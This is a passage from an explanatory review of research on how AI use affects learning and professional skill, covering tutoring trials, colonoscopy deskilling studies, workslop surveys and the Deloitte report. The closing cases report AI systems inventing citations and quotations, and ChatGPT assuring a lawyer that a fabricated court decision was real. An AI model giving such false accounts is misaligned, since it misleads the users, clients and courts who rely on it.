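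GPT Base was right 51% of the time when the researchers asked it "What is the answer?" ten times for each of the 57 practice problems. Its mistakes might have taught students the wrong methods, or students might have copied its answers without learning any method. Bastani and colleagues think copying caused most of the harm. On problems where GPT-4 often reasoned wrongly, practice scores were lower, but scores on the matching exam problems weren't clearly lower. Students were also no better at catching slips in arithmetic, which they knew well, than at catching faulty reasoning. With GPT Base, between half and two-thirds of students' first messages, depending on the session, just asked for the answer or pasted in the question. With GPT Tutor, the most common first message by the last session was the student's own attempt.

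This is good evidence of copying, but wrong answers may have done some of the harm too. On problems that GPT-4 always got right, the estimated loss in the exam was 3.5 points, give or take about 5, so there may have been no loss at all. The cause matters because current models rarely get school mathematics wrong, so any harm from wrong answers should mostly have gone by now. Copying could do more harm than before, since a student whose chatbot is always right has even less reason to work through the problem.

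### Why AI tutoring did better at Harvard

Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, compared an AI tutor with a physics class for 194 Harvard undergraduates in autumn 2023. Students had lessons on surface tension and fluid flow in consecutive weeks, one in class and the other from the tutor. The class was a demanding comparison because it used active learning, in which students struggle with problems together before the teacher explains them. According to *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, the version published in 2025, students learned significantly more with the tutor, and in less time.

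Kestin gave the tutor the activities and feedback notes he had prepared for the class, and told it to encourage students to try a problem before it revealed the answer, according to the public broadcaster KQED. GPT Base had no such instruction, which may be why it did harm. But GPT Tutor also withheld answers and worked from teachers' material, and its students did no better in the exam than those with a textbook. Making students try first can therefore more easily explain why the Harvard tutor did no harm than why it helped.

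The rest of the difference between the two results may come from what the AI replaced. In Turkey, every student had the same lesson from a teacher, and the AI changed only the practice that followed. At Harvard, the tutor gave the lesson, so it was compared with a class that usually has to move at one pace for everybody. Harvard undergraduates may also need less protection from the temptation to copy than teenagers at school. The two trials differ in too many ways to show which of these mattered, and two physics lessons are little evidence about a whole course.

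People can still learn when they are shown the solution. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* tested worked solutions to mathematics problems with 274 people. Those who got ChatGPT's help improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got no help. The difference between the gains from ChatGPT's help and from human tutors' help could have been due to chance.

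The newer school study *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* looked at AI-supported mentoring for disadvantaged students. The AI couldn't supply answers and focused on strategy and reflection. The study concludes that such AI can help students regulate their own learning, a useful habit but not the same as a higher mark in mathematics. Microsoft, which sells AI to schools, also warns in *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025) that general chatbots without teaching guardrails can harm critical thinking.

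A better model may not be enough to improve learning. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis from May 2026, found no reliable difference in effect between older and newer versions of ChatGPT, or across subjects or course lengths. However, a meta-analysis can miss real differences if it includes few studies or if the studies differ widely.

### Programmers learning a new library

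*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 52 programmers. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and had little to gain from the result. None of the programmers had used Trio, a library of ready-made code for writing programs that do several things at once. They had 35 minutes for two tasks, one of which was to write a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. Everyone could search the web, and half also had a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete, correct code on request. All 52 then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

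The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point test, a gap of about 15 percentage points (reported as 17% in the paper). If scores follow a bell curve, a programmer who had worked without AI would outscore one who had used it about 70% of the time. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors (typically three, compared with one) and had to fix them themselves. The AI group was not reliably faster on average, but all 26 of its members finished both tasks, compared with 22 of the 26 who worked without it.

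Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users by how they had worked.

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
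| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The seven people who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI, and were nearly as quick as those who had the AI write everything. The best scores came from people who let the AI write the code and then questioned it about the code, but there were only two of them. Because participants chose how to work, the scores in the table don't prove that asking questions would have helped the others. A curious programmer may both ask for explanations and do well on quizzes. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to the quiz score.

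More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, though Anthropic calls them "mostly junior", and the group without AI scored higher at every level of experience. Still, the participants earned a flat fee, were told to finish quickly, and might never use Trio again. People who needed the library for their jobs might have been more attentive.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a newer experiment with logic puzzles. People took a test without AI before and after a stage in which they could ask AI for help. Their skills developed less when the AI's help displaced their own reasoning. Here too, people chose when to ask for help.

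### AI summaries and people's sense of what they have learned

In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Melumad and Yun (2025) ran seven experiments with 10,462 people, who learned about a topic from either AI summaries or ordinary web search and then wrote advice on it. Those who had used AI put in less effort and wrote shorter, more generic advice with fewer facts, as Melumad describes in *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*. Melumad and Yun argue that people who have to find and combine sources gain deeper knowledge, even when the summary contains the same core facts.

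According to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article* (2025), 1,501 people who didn't know how the writers had done their research found the AI group's advice less helpful and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. Lay readers in the medical and legal experiments had much more trouble judging content, possibly because the participants in this study wrote the advice themselves, so no AI had polished it.

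Participants may have written shorter advice out of laziness as well as ignorance. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that their pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice. A test of what they remembered would be better evidence of what they knew.

Melumad and Yun's participants who had used AI said they had learned less. Some of Shen and Tamkin's programmers also noticed a problem, writing afterwards that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. The Turkish students were less aware of how they had done. Those who had practised with GPT Base did worse in the exam, but afterwards rated neither their learning nor their exam performance detectably lower than other students did. Students with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better in the exam.

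The Turkish students had just got through more practice problems than they could have alone, which must have felt like progress. A programmer who pastes in code without reading it, by contrast, probably knows that he hasn't read it. Students in both chatbot groups were also willing to give up more exam time for AI help, about two minutes more for GPT Base and four for GPT Tutor. That wasn't necessarily a misjudgment, since the help would probably have raised their marks.

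### "Your Brain on ChatGPT"

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) is the most famous study of AI and learning, but it may also be the weakest one here. In it, 54 people wrote essays in three sessions, using ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools, while electrodes on their scalps recorded their brain activity. According to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, the volunteers came from five universities around Boston and had 20 minutes for questions like "should we always think before we speak?"

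ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely the signals from different parts of the brain are related. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. In a fourth session with 18 people, those who had used ChatGPT wrote unaided, and those who had written unaided used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users still showed reduced connectivity in some frequency bands. Kosmyna and colleagues warn of an accumulating "cognitive debt".

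In a comment on that paper, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that the design needed about 159 participants. They also object that the researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain data without making clear how they corrected for so many, which makes chance findings likely. In the original paper, a "significant connection" was one that was stronger in one group than in another, so counting such connections doesn't measure how hard anyone's brain was working. The original paper also contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately in the fourth session.

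Even if the measurements are right, they don't show much about learning. People naturally find it harder to quote sentences they didn't write, and Stanković and colleagues note that understanding an essay matters more than reciting it. Lower connectivity could mean that the task was easier or that the writers were less motivated. The search-engine group quoted about as well as the people with no tools, which doesn't fit the idea that more help means more cognitive debt. By the fourth session, the former ChatGPT users had also had less practice at writing unaided than the people who had done it three times. The study justifies a larger one, but it isn't good evidence that ChatGPT damages anyone's brain or ability to write.

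### AI scripts in a real exam

A student who has learned little may still get a good mark if the exam is unsupervised. *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) describes a test at the University of Reading in summer 2023. The researchers submitted 63 scripts by GPT-4, alongside 1,134 real ones, to exams that students took at home in five psychology modules. The markers didn't know about the test. The researchers left GPT-4's wording unedited, which should have made its scripts easier to spot than those of a careful cheat.

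Markers flagged four of the 63 AI scripts for any kind of concern, so 94% went undetected. They mentioned AI in only two cases, and none of the 17 essays was flagged. On average, the AI scripts scored a little more than 5 percentage points higher than the students' own, or just over half a degree class. Only 16% of the students' scripts beat the typical AI script on the same module. The exception was the one final-year module, where the AI scripts scored near the bottom, but there were only three of them.

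The detection rate doesn't by itself show how well markers could tell AI scripts from real ones. If they had also flagged 6% of the real scripts, or about 72, a flagged script would have been no more likely than an unflagged one to be AI-written. Scarfe and colleagues point out that some of the real students had probably used AI as well.

GPT-4 may have written better answers than most second-year students, in which case the markers graded it fairly. But it would be a mistake to treat such a mark as evidence that a student knows psychology, because a student at Reading could have got one by pasting the question into GPT-4. That possibility also makes a degree a weaker signal to employers.

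In 2023, universities were only beginning to react. By the time the study appeared, some had gone back to supervised exams, while many had kept the take-home exams they introduced during the pandemic. Scarfe and colleagues expect assessment to incorporate AI, because they doubt that markers will ever detect it reliably and because supervised exams don't solve the problem of coursework. *Could ChatGPT get an engineering degree?* recommends in-person exams for factual knowledge or, if those aren't possible, assignments that assume students will use AI.

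Telling people not to use AI isn't enough to stop them. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the programmers assigned to work without AI used it anyway. About 25% still did in the next pilot, after a clearer warning, so the researchers had to switch to a platform where they could record people's screens.

Supervised tests, written or oral, can also help distinguish people who learn with AI from those who let it do the work. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete without supervision, from 2018 to 2025. Ordinary users whose practice records showed signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly. Among newer users who reached a major student contest that bans AI, those whose records shifted more towards the same pattern tended to do better without AI. The study's explanation is that qualifying for the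 contest filters out people who use AI in place of practice. That fits the data, but the contestants may have been more talented or determined to begin with.

### Never-skilling and deskilling

Never-skilling means failing to acquire a skill because a tool did the work during training. Deskilling means losing a skill through lack of unaided practice. A pharmacy student who has a chatbot answer every question about drug interactions may never learn them, while a pharmacist who once knew them may forget them after years of relying on software to check for them.

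The trials in Turkey and with Trio are relevant to never-skilling because they tested people on material they were still learning. Both assigned AI use at random, so they are good evidence that it caused the lower scores. But they show only that people had learned less by the end of a session. Another evening of revision might make up the difference, so the trials don't show that people would never learn the material.

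Some evidence suggests longer-lasting effects. *PAUSE* (2026) summarises an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could do for them, and they did worse on later supervised questions. Nobody assigned these students to use AI, so other changes since 2022 could have contributed.

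Never-skilling matters only if people will still need the skill. Bastani and colleagues accept that calculators reduced the need for arithmetic, but argue that ChatGPT is different because it is so often wrong. For school mathematics, that argument is much weaker now than it was in 2023. It still applies where somebody has to check the AI's work, and Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap in the skill programmers need to do that checking.

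None of these studies shows deskilling. To show it, researchers would have to measure a skill, let people rely on AI for months, and test them again without it, alongside a similar group who had kept practising. The logic-puzzle experiment tested people before and after but measured only short-term learning. Kosmyna's volunteers could presumably already write essays, but the ChatGPT group didn't write one unaided until the fourth session, so there is no earlier unaided essay to compare it with. Students are also poor subjects for studying the loss of expert skills, such as an experienced doctor's ability to spot tumours, which took years to develop and might take months of disuse to fade.

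## Observational studies of skill loss at work

Automation much simpler than a chatbot can erode professionals' skills. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) considered industrial plants where a computer controls the process and a human operator monitors it, ready to take over if something goes wrong. The operator gets little practice running the plant by hand. Physical skills fade without use, and rarely used knowledge becomes harder to recall, so a once-experienced operator may be inexperienced by the time they have to take over.

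Taking over also demands more skill than routine operation did, because something is probably wrong with the process. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most investment in operator training. She also doubts that operators can supervise such systems well between interventions. Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Operators also have to check a computer that was installed because it does the job better than they do.

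Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Use It or Lose It*, the pilots still scanned their instruments and handled the controls well, even if they rarely practised. But they had become less proficient at some of the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

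Manual flying skill may also decline. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 randomly selected pilots fly a landing approach by hand, and accuracy differed between groups with different amounts of practice. But neither study followed the same pilots through years of automated flying, so some of the differences may predate it.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

The best-known study of AI and deskilling is about colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths that could turn into cancer. The AI draws boxes around suspicious spots on the video but writes no text, so the study is evidence about deskilling but not about the effects of fluent, confident writing.

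Four Polish centres introduced the AI tool in late 2021 as part of a larger trial. From then on, it switched on or off automatically depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The study left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, to give doctors time to get used to the tool. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years' experience on average.

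The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a precancerous growth) or a cancer. It fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). At the old rate, doctors would have found an adenoma or cancer in about 184 of the later 648 patients, or about 39 more than they did. The true fall could plausibly have been from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

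| Examinations without AI | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Found at least one adenoma or cancer | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Adenomas per patient who had any found | 1.91 | 1.92 |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |
| Found a cancer | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Only the difference in the first row was too large to attribute to chance. The second row is consistent with it, since adenomas per examination also fell by about a fifth. That measure varies more from patient to patient, so a fall of the same size is harder to distinguish from chance.

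If doctors had been overlooking more growths, they would probably have found fewer in patients who had several, but the other rows show that the average stayed the same. This hints that fewer of the later patients had adenomas to begin with. Detection of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, didn't change either. But both results are imprecise, and the rate for advanced adenomas could have fallen by almost half without the study detecting it.

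### Other explanations for the fall

In the later period, the detection rate was 25.3% (186 of 734) with AI and 22.4% without it, a difference that could be chance. The rate with AI was also lower than the 28.4% before anyone had the tool. The paper therefore doesn't show that AI still finds more cancers overall, which is how the computer scientist Allan Tucker reads it in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*.

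A meta-analysis of 44 randomised trials, cited by Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, found that such tools raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%. With a similar gain of 8 points, the Polish doctors should have reached about 30% on the days when the AI was on. Detection was lower than before whether the AI was on or off, as one would expect if something else had changed at the centres. But deskilling would produce the same pattern if the tool didn't help much.

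Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in the Science Media Centre's collection that doctors may have been tired or short of time. The waiting-list patients may also have been less likely to have adenomas.

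Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, and the result barely changed. But they split age into only two groups, under 60 and 60 or over, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients. They also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou adds that it is unclear from the paper whether all the later patients examined without AI had been randomly assigned to that group.

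The fall also varied between centres. Detection dropped by 12.1 and 8.4 points at the two centres that started with the highest rates. At the other two, it dropped by about 4 points and less than 1 point, calculated from the paper's counts. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that an unusually high rate over three months is partly luck and tends to come down by itself.

Even if the AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it, because these doctors still did nearly half of their later examinations without AI. A doctor with 27 years' experience would be unlikely to forget how to spot an adenoma in three months on that schedule. Osmani suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead, and Budzyń and colleagues suspect that they became less motivated and less focused when the tool was off. A lapse of attention can harm a patient as much as a lost skill, but it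 should be easier to reverse.

Several doctors responded in the same journal. In one letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be reallocating their skills, spending less effort on watching every frame and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. That change could be worthwhile, but the letter gives no evidence that it happened, and none of the outcomes in the Polish study clearly improved.

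Levartovsky and Kopylov, who are more worried, cite an experiment in which doctors looked at less of the image when AI was on. They conclude that doctors wait for the AI to mark something instead of searching. This is a plausible mechanism for skill loss, but the experiment didn't test whether the habit persists once the AI is off. In their reply, Budzyń and two colleagues describe their study as hypothesis-generating and call for trials to test whether the effect is real.

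### Studies that found no loss

A Japanese hospital put an AI tool for detecting adenomas in half of its examination rooms and followed 53 doctors for three years. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, matched 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. In the rooms without AI, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas before the tool arrived kept getting better, while weaker doctors showed no significant change.

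Doctors may improve over three years for many reasons, so this result doesn't show that AI taught them anything. General improvement could also have hidden a small loss of skill. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, points out that the study covered a single centre and that the research team included developers of the tool. The editorial also wrongly says that the fall in Poland was greatest among less experienced doctors, when all 19 doctors there were experienced.

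Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that doctors in the Japanese data found 31 invasive cancers without the tool and only 16 with it. They suggest that the tool distracts doctors with trivial growths. They make a similar point about high-grade adenomas, but those counts hardly differ (79 without the tool and 72 with it). *Reply to Henry and East* reports these adenomas as 4.6% and 3.0%, apparently of all the growths found. Those percentages make the tool look worse simply because it finds more small growths.

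The difference in cancers is harder to dismiss. The reply attributes it to unmeasured differences between the patients, on the grounds that doctors would be unlikely to need a tool to see cancers that averaged 20.6 mm across. Whatever the cause, the finding concerns what doctors miss while the AI is on.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) is the nearest thing to a replication of the Polish study. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori was also an author of the Polish study, so the two results don't come from opposing research groups.

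| Found a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The tool helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group performed detectably better or worse after using it than before. Three of the six experienced doctors got worse and three improved, which looks like ordinary variation.

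This is a better test of deskilling than the Polish study because the doctors worked with AI for a long time and then stopped using it, but it still can't rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The measure also leaves out growths under 5 mm, which are the ones these tools mostly help find. Some inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and by then they'd had about two years to improve anyway.

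Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. If relying on AI makes doctors temporarily less attentive, the effect could show up in Poland and wear off in Norway. No one has yet tested this by following the same doctors through both arrangements.

A much larger American study makes the overall fall in Poland look unusual. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies at veterans' hospitals. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that got the devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at those that didn't. These figures don't show how well the doctors would have done without the devices.

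In the October 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or weakly designed studies and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is. That seems right for colonoscopy. The Polish result is a good reason to run a proper trial, but it doesn't show that AI made these doctors worse.

### What office workers report

Most office work has no agreed measure of performance, as colonoscopy does, so researchers often ask people about themselves instead. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 knowledge workers about 936 times they had used generative AI at work. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking on the task, and people with more confidence in themselves reported more. They also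 said their thinking had shifted towards checking the AI's output, fitting it into their work and overseeing the task.

This survey can't show that AI weakens critical thinking, although press coverage often treats it as evidence of that. Nobody tested how well the respondents could think, with or without AI, and people can think less about a task without losing the ability to think about it. People may also trust AI most on easy tasks, which require little thought.

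Self-reports can also be sincere but wrong. Someone who skims a memo and finds no mistakes may honestly remember checking it. The programmers in METR's first trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower, and speed is easier to notice than the quality of one's own reasoning. This makes it hard to interpret a survey of US health workers, reported in Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, in which 77% of physicians worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

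The same article describes a case closer to deskilling. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, studied accountants who had used an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade. When they no longer had it, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Ten years of disuse is a far more believable cause of forgetting than three months of alternating days, but it is also longer than anyone has used ChatGPT.

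### When losing a skill matters

The accountants' forgetting became a problem only when the software went away. Whether a lost skill matters on average depends on how much the tool adds and how often it is available. Suppose doctors who have never used AI find adenomas in 36.7% of examinations, and doctors using it find them in 44.7%, as in the trials that Zhou cites. Suppose also that relying on AI cuts a doctor's unaided rate by 6 points, to 30.7%. If AI is available for a share *a* of examinations, introducing it raises detection when:

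*44.7a + 30.7(1 − a) > 36.7*

*14a > 6*

*a > 0.43*

A tool that worked in 99 examinations out of 100 would bring detection to 44.6%, and the lost skill would hardly matter.

Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility that doctors in the trials had already become worse at unaided examinations through using AI on other patients, which would exaggerate the tool's benefit. If the doctors' original detection rate was 42.7%, the tool would have to be available 75% of the time to make up for the loss, and would add only 2 points even if it were always available. If the Polish figures are taken at face value, detection would be lower than before even with the AI always on.

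Detection is also only an indirect measure of cancer prevention. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, notes that many of the extra adenomas detected are very small, and that no randomised trial has yet shown that these tools reduce cancer or deaths.

Many skills can be lost without much harm. In The New York Times' *Are AI tools making doctors worse at their jobs?*, the physician Robert Wachter notes that many doctors would struggle to examine a heart and lungs without a stethoscope, the way doctors did in the 1700s. Nobody thinks they should practise doing so. AI systems are less dependable than stethoscopes because a cyberattack could disable them for every doctor in a hospital at once, as the computer scientist Catherine Menon warns in the Science Media Centre's collection.

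If the tool needs someone to catch its mistakes, the doctor's skill matters even when the AI is on. The New York Times article gives the example of a change in overhead lighting, which can throw an AI's results off completely. A doctor who can no longer recognise an adenoma unaided would struggle to notice the errors. An average like the one above would then leave out part of the harm of losing the skill.

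But keeping a skilled human in charge doesn't guarantee better results either. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic cases, physicians without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 by itself scored 92%. Written cases are tidier than real ones, in which the patient may not mention the important symptom. Still, these physicians had kept their skills and gained little from GPT-4, even though it scored higher than they did. If an AI is more accurate than its supervisor, the supervisor needs to be good at recognising its particular mistakes, which may require different training from learning to do the whole job by hand.

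Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of 1983 relied on the skills of supervisors who had once run them manually, and that later operators couldn't be expected to have those skills. A pharmacist who learned drug interactions before her software could check them may forget many of the details with little harm, as long as the software works. She will probably still think to ask a man buying ibuprofen what else he takes, and the software can't flag an interaction with warfarin if nobody has entered that he takes it. Her successor may have to learn to ask that question without ever having needed to know which drugs interact.

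## Cases and records from offices, courts, hiring and journals

People who use AI at work usually pass the result to someone else, such as a client, a judge or an employer. The recipient rarely knows how much of it a person has checked. Evidence of what happens next comes from surveys of office workers, letters between a firm and its client, court rulings, and databases of job applications and research papers.

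### Workslop

Workslop is AI-generated work that looks finished but does not advance the task, so the recipient must repair it. The word comes from BetterUp Labs and Stanford University's Social Media Lab, which surveyed 1,150 full-time US desk workers online in August and September 2025. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* reports that 40% had received some in the past month, and that each incident took an average of 1 hour 56 minutes to deal with. *Is AI-generated ‘workslop’ to blame for a lack of productivity gains?* (Nolan, 2025) reports that just under half of it passed between colleagues at the same level. But 16% of respondents said they had received it from managers or others above them.

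Half of the people who received workslop saw the sender as less capable, 42% saw the sender as less trustworthy, and 32% didn't want to work with that person again. In experiments, people also think less of colleagues who use AI, even when the work is the same. The workslop recipients' reaction is easier to defend, because they thought the work was bad.

BetterUp puts the cost for a company of 10,000 people at $9 million a year:

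*$186 a month × 4,000 affected employees × 12 months = $8.9 million*

The 4,000 are the 40% who receive workslop, and the $186 comes from respondents' own estimates of their time and salaries. A single incident of 1 hour 56 minutes would cost that much only if the worker earned about $96 an hour, or $200,000 a year, so affected workers presumably dealt with more than one incident a month. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) cites slightly different figures, 38% of desk workers and 3.4 hours a month, apparently from the same research. At 3.4 hours, the $186 works out to a more believable $55 an hour.

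The bigger problem is that recipients decided for themselves whether AI had written something and whether it was any good. *Is there an AI workslop problem?* (Collins, 2025) quotes the survey question, which asked about work that respondents "believe is AI-generated" and that looked complete but was unhelpful, low quality or apparently done with too little effort. In experiments, people do little better than chance at identifying AI writing, though colleagues who know each other's writing may do better. A useful memo could also count as workslop if it seemed to have taken no effort. And the survey couldn't count bad work that recipients mistook for good work.

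Collins also objects that the survey has no comparison with work done without AI. People sent bad memos before ChatGPT, and someone who now sends a poor AI memo might otherwise have written a worse one. It also had no questions about time saved by good AI work. He is right that the survey can't show AI lowers productivity, but the respondents may still have a fair complaint, because AI can save the sender an hour and create two hours of extra work for the recipient. Choudhuri and colleagues describe this as an old problem with collaborative technology, in which one person gets the benefit and another does more work.

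The figures for senders are less clear. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) reports that 18% of people who use AI at work admitted sending unhelpful or low-quality AI content, while BetterUp says 53% of employees admit to sending workslop at least some of the time. The figures may come from different questions or different ways of grouping the answers.

BetterUp sells workplace coaching, and its advice favors its own product. It says trust within a team reduces workslop by 61%, and that this trust doesn't come "from a better AI tool". But workslop could instead reduce trust, since people who keep receiving bad work from colleagues have good reason to trust them less.

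Interviews suggest that many workers are comfortable letting AI hide how little effort they made. *The Fabricated Front* (Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra, 2026) used an AI model to classify 1,250 short interviews about AI at work, which another AI had conducted. In interviews where the effort behind the work came up, 82% of workers described obscuring it or letting AI obscure it, and about 5% described avoiding this. Workers, especially scientists, were more careful about whether they could stand behind the content. One scientist said that about half the time the AI supplied quotations that didn't exist, and that an application containing nonsense couldn't go to reviewers "who know the subject". The model often disagreed with human coders when classifying whether workers stood behind the content, so the comparison with effort is rough. Still, it makes sense that people check more carefully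 when they expect an expert to read the result.

### The Deloitte report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the IT system behind its automated welfare penalties. The contract was worth A$440,000.

Deloitte (2025) explained in a letter to the Department of Finance how it had used AI in the review. The client had agreed that Deloitte could use it to analyse the system's code. At the end of the review, Deloitte's staff also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format draft citations, two tasks that the letter calls "publishing related". A model that can't find the missing part of a citation may supply a plausible one, just as DeepSeek-V3 supplied birthdays in the requested format.

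Deloitte's staff reviewed the output, corrected some errors and missed others. In its apology to the client, Deloitte (2025) admitted that its staff had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes.

Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that the client also looked at the footnotes. Three days before delivery, an official sent Deloitte a list of twelve "formatting issues", nine of which were broken links in footnotes. A stray space explained six of those nine, so it was reasonable to treat most of them as typing errors. But checking links couldn't expose an invented book that had no link.

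The department published the 237-page report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of the book, and its title seemed outside her field. He told the Associated Press (2025) that he knew instantly it was either invented by AI or "the world's best kept secret". He found up to 20 errors and alerted the media.

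On 22 August, the client received questions from a journalist. Crawford had confirmed that two books attributed to her didn't exist, and the report cited one of them on five pages. A second set followed five days later. The report misspelled Justice Davies's name as "Davis" and quoted her from paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that had no such paragraphs.

Rudge's expertise made him suspicious, but anyone could have confirmed the suspicion by searching a library catalogue. Earlier readers apparently had no reason to check, because the references had publishers, dates and page numbers and came from a well-known firm.

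Most of the other references were also real. Officials later checked them one by one, and in the first 45 entries of their table they marked 32 as accurate and 13 for review. Many of the 13 had minor faults, such as two authors with their first names swapped. But officials couldn't find four of the sources, and a fifth was one of the Crawford books. If someone had looked up three of the 45 at random, the chance of missing all five would have been:

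*(40 ÷ 45) × (39 ÷ 44) × (38 ÷ 43) = 70%*

A quick spot check would therefore probably have made the reader more confident in the report.

Deloitte repaid A$97,587, about 22% of the fee, and issued a corrected version. The deputy secretary responsible, Rishniw (2025), complained in a letter to Deloitte that it had never told her department that AI had caused the errors. The Department of Finance learned of the errors from the press, according to *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), the Australian Greens party's account of a Senate hearing.

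The recommendations didn't change, perhaps because they rested on the analysis of the code, which the false references didn't affect. Rudge said that the report cited his colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy", without anyone having read it. He considered the invented quotation more serious, because the report was in effect an audit of whether the government was obeying the law.

According to Deloitte, people wrote most of the report and AI introduced the errors in the final stages, during work that seemed too routine to need much checking. This may not have been an isolated failure, since Fortune (2025) reported in November that another Deloitte report, for a government in Canada, also appeared to contain invented research.

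### A court filing with invented cases

In *Mata v. Avianca*, one of the first known court cases of this kind, Roberto Mata sued the airline in New York, saying that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. Steven Schwartz, one of Mata's lawyers, asked ChatGPT for earlier decisions that would help, and it supplied several, with case names, courts and quotations. Another lawyer at the firm, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing in March 2023 without reading the decisions. He relied on Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years.

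Avianca's lawyers told the court about two weeks later that they couldn't find most of the decisions. The judge, Kevin Castel, couldn't find them either and ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. Schwartz went back to ChatGPT for the text, and Mata's lawyers filed what it wrote. When Schwartz asked whether one of the decisions was real, ChatGPT said it was.

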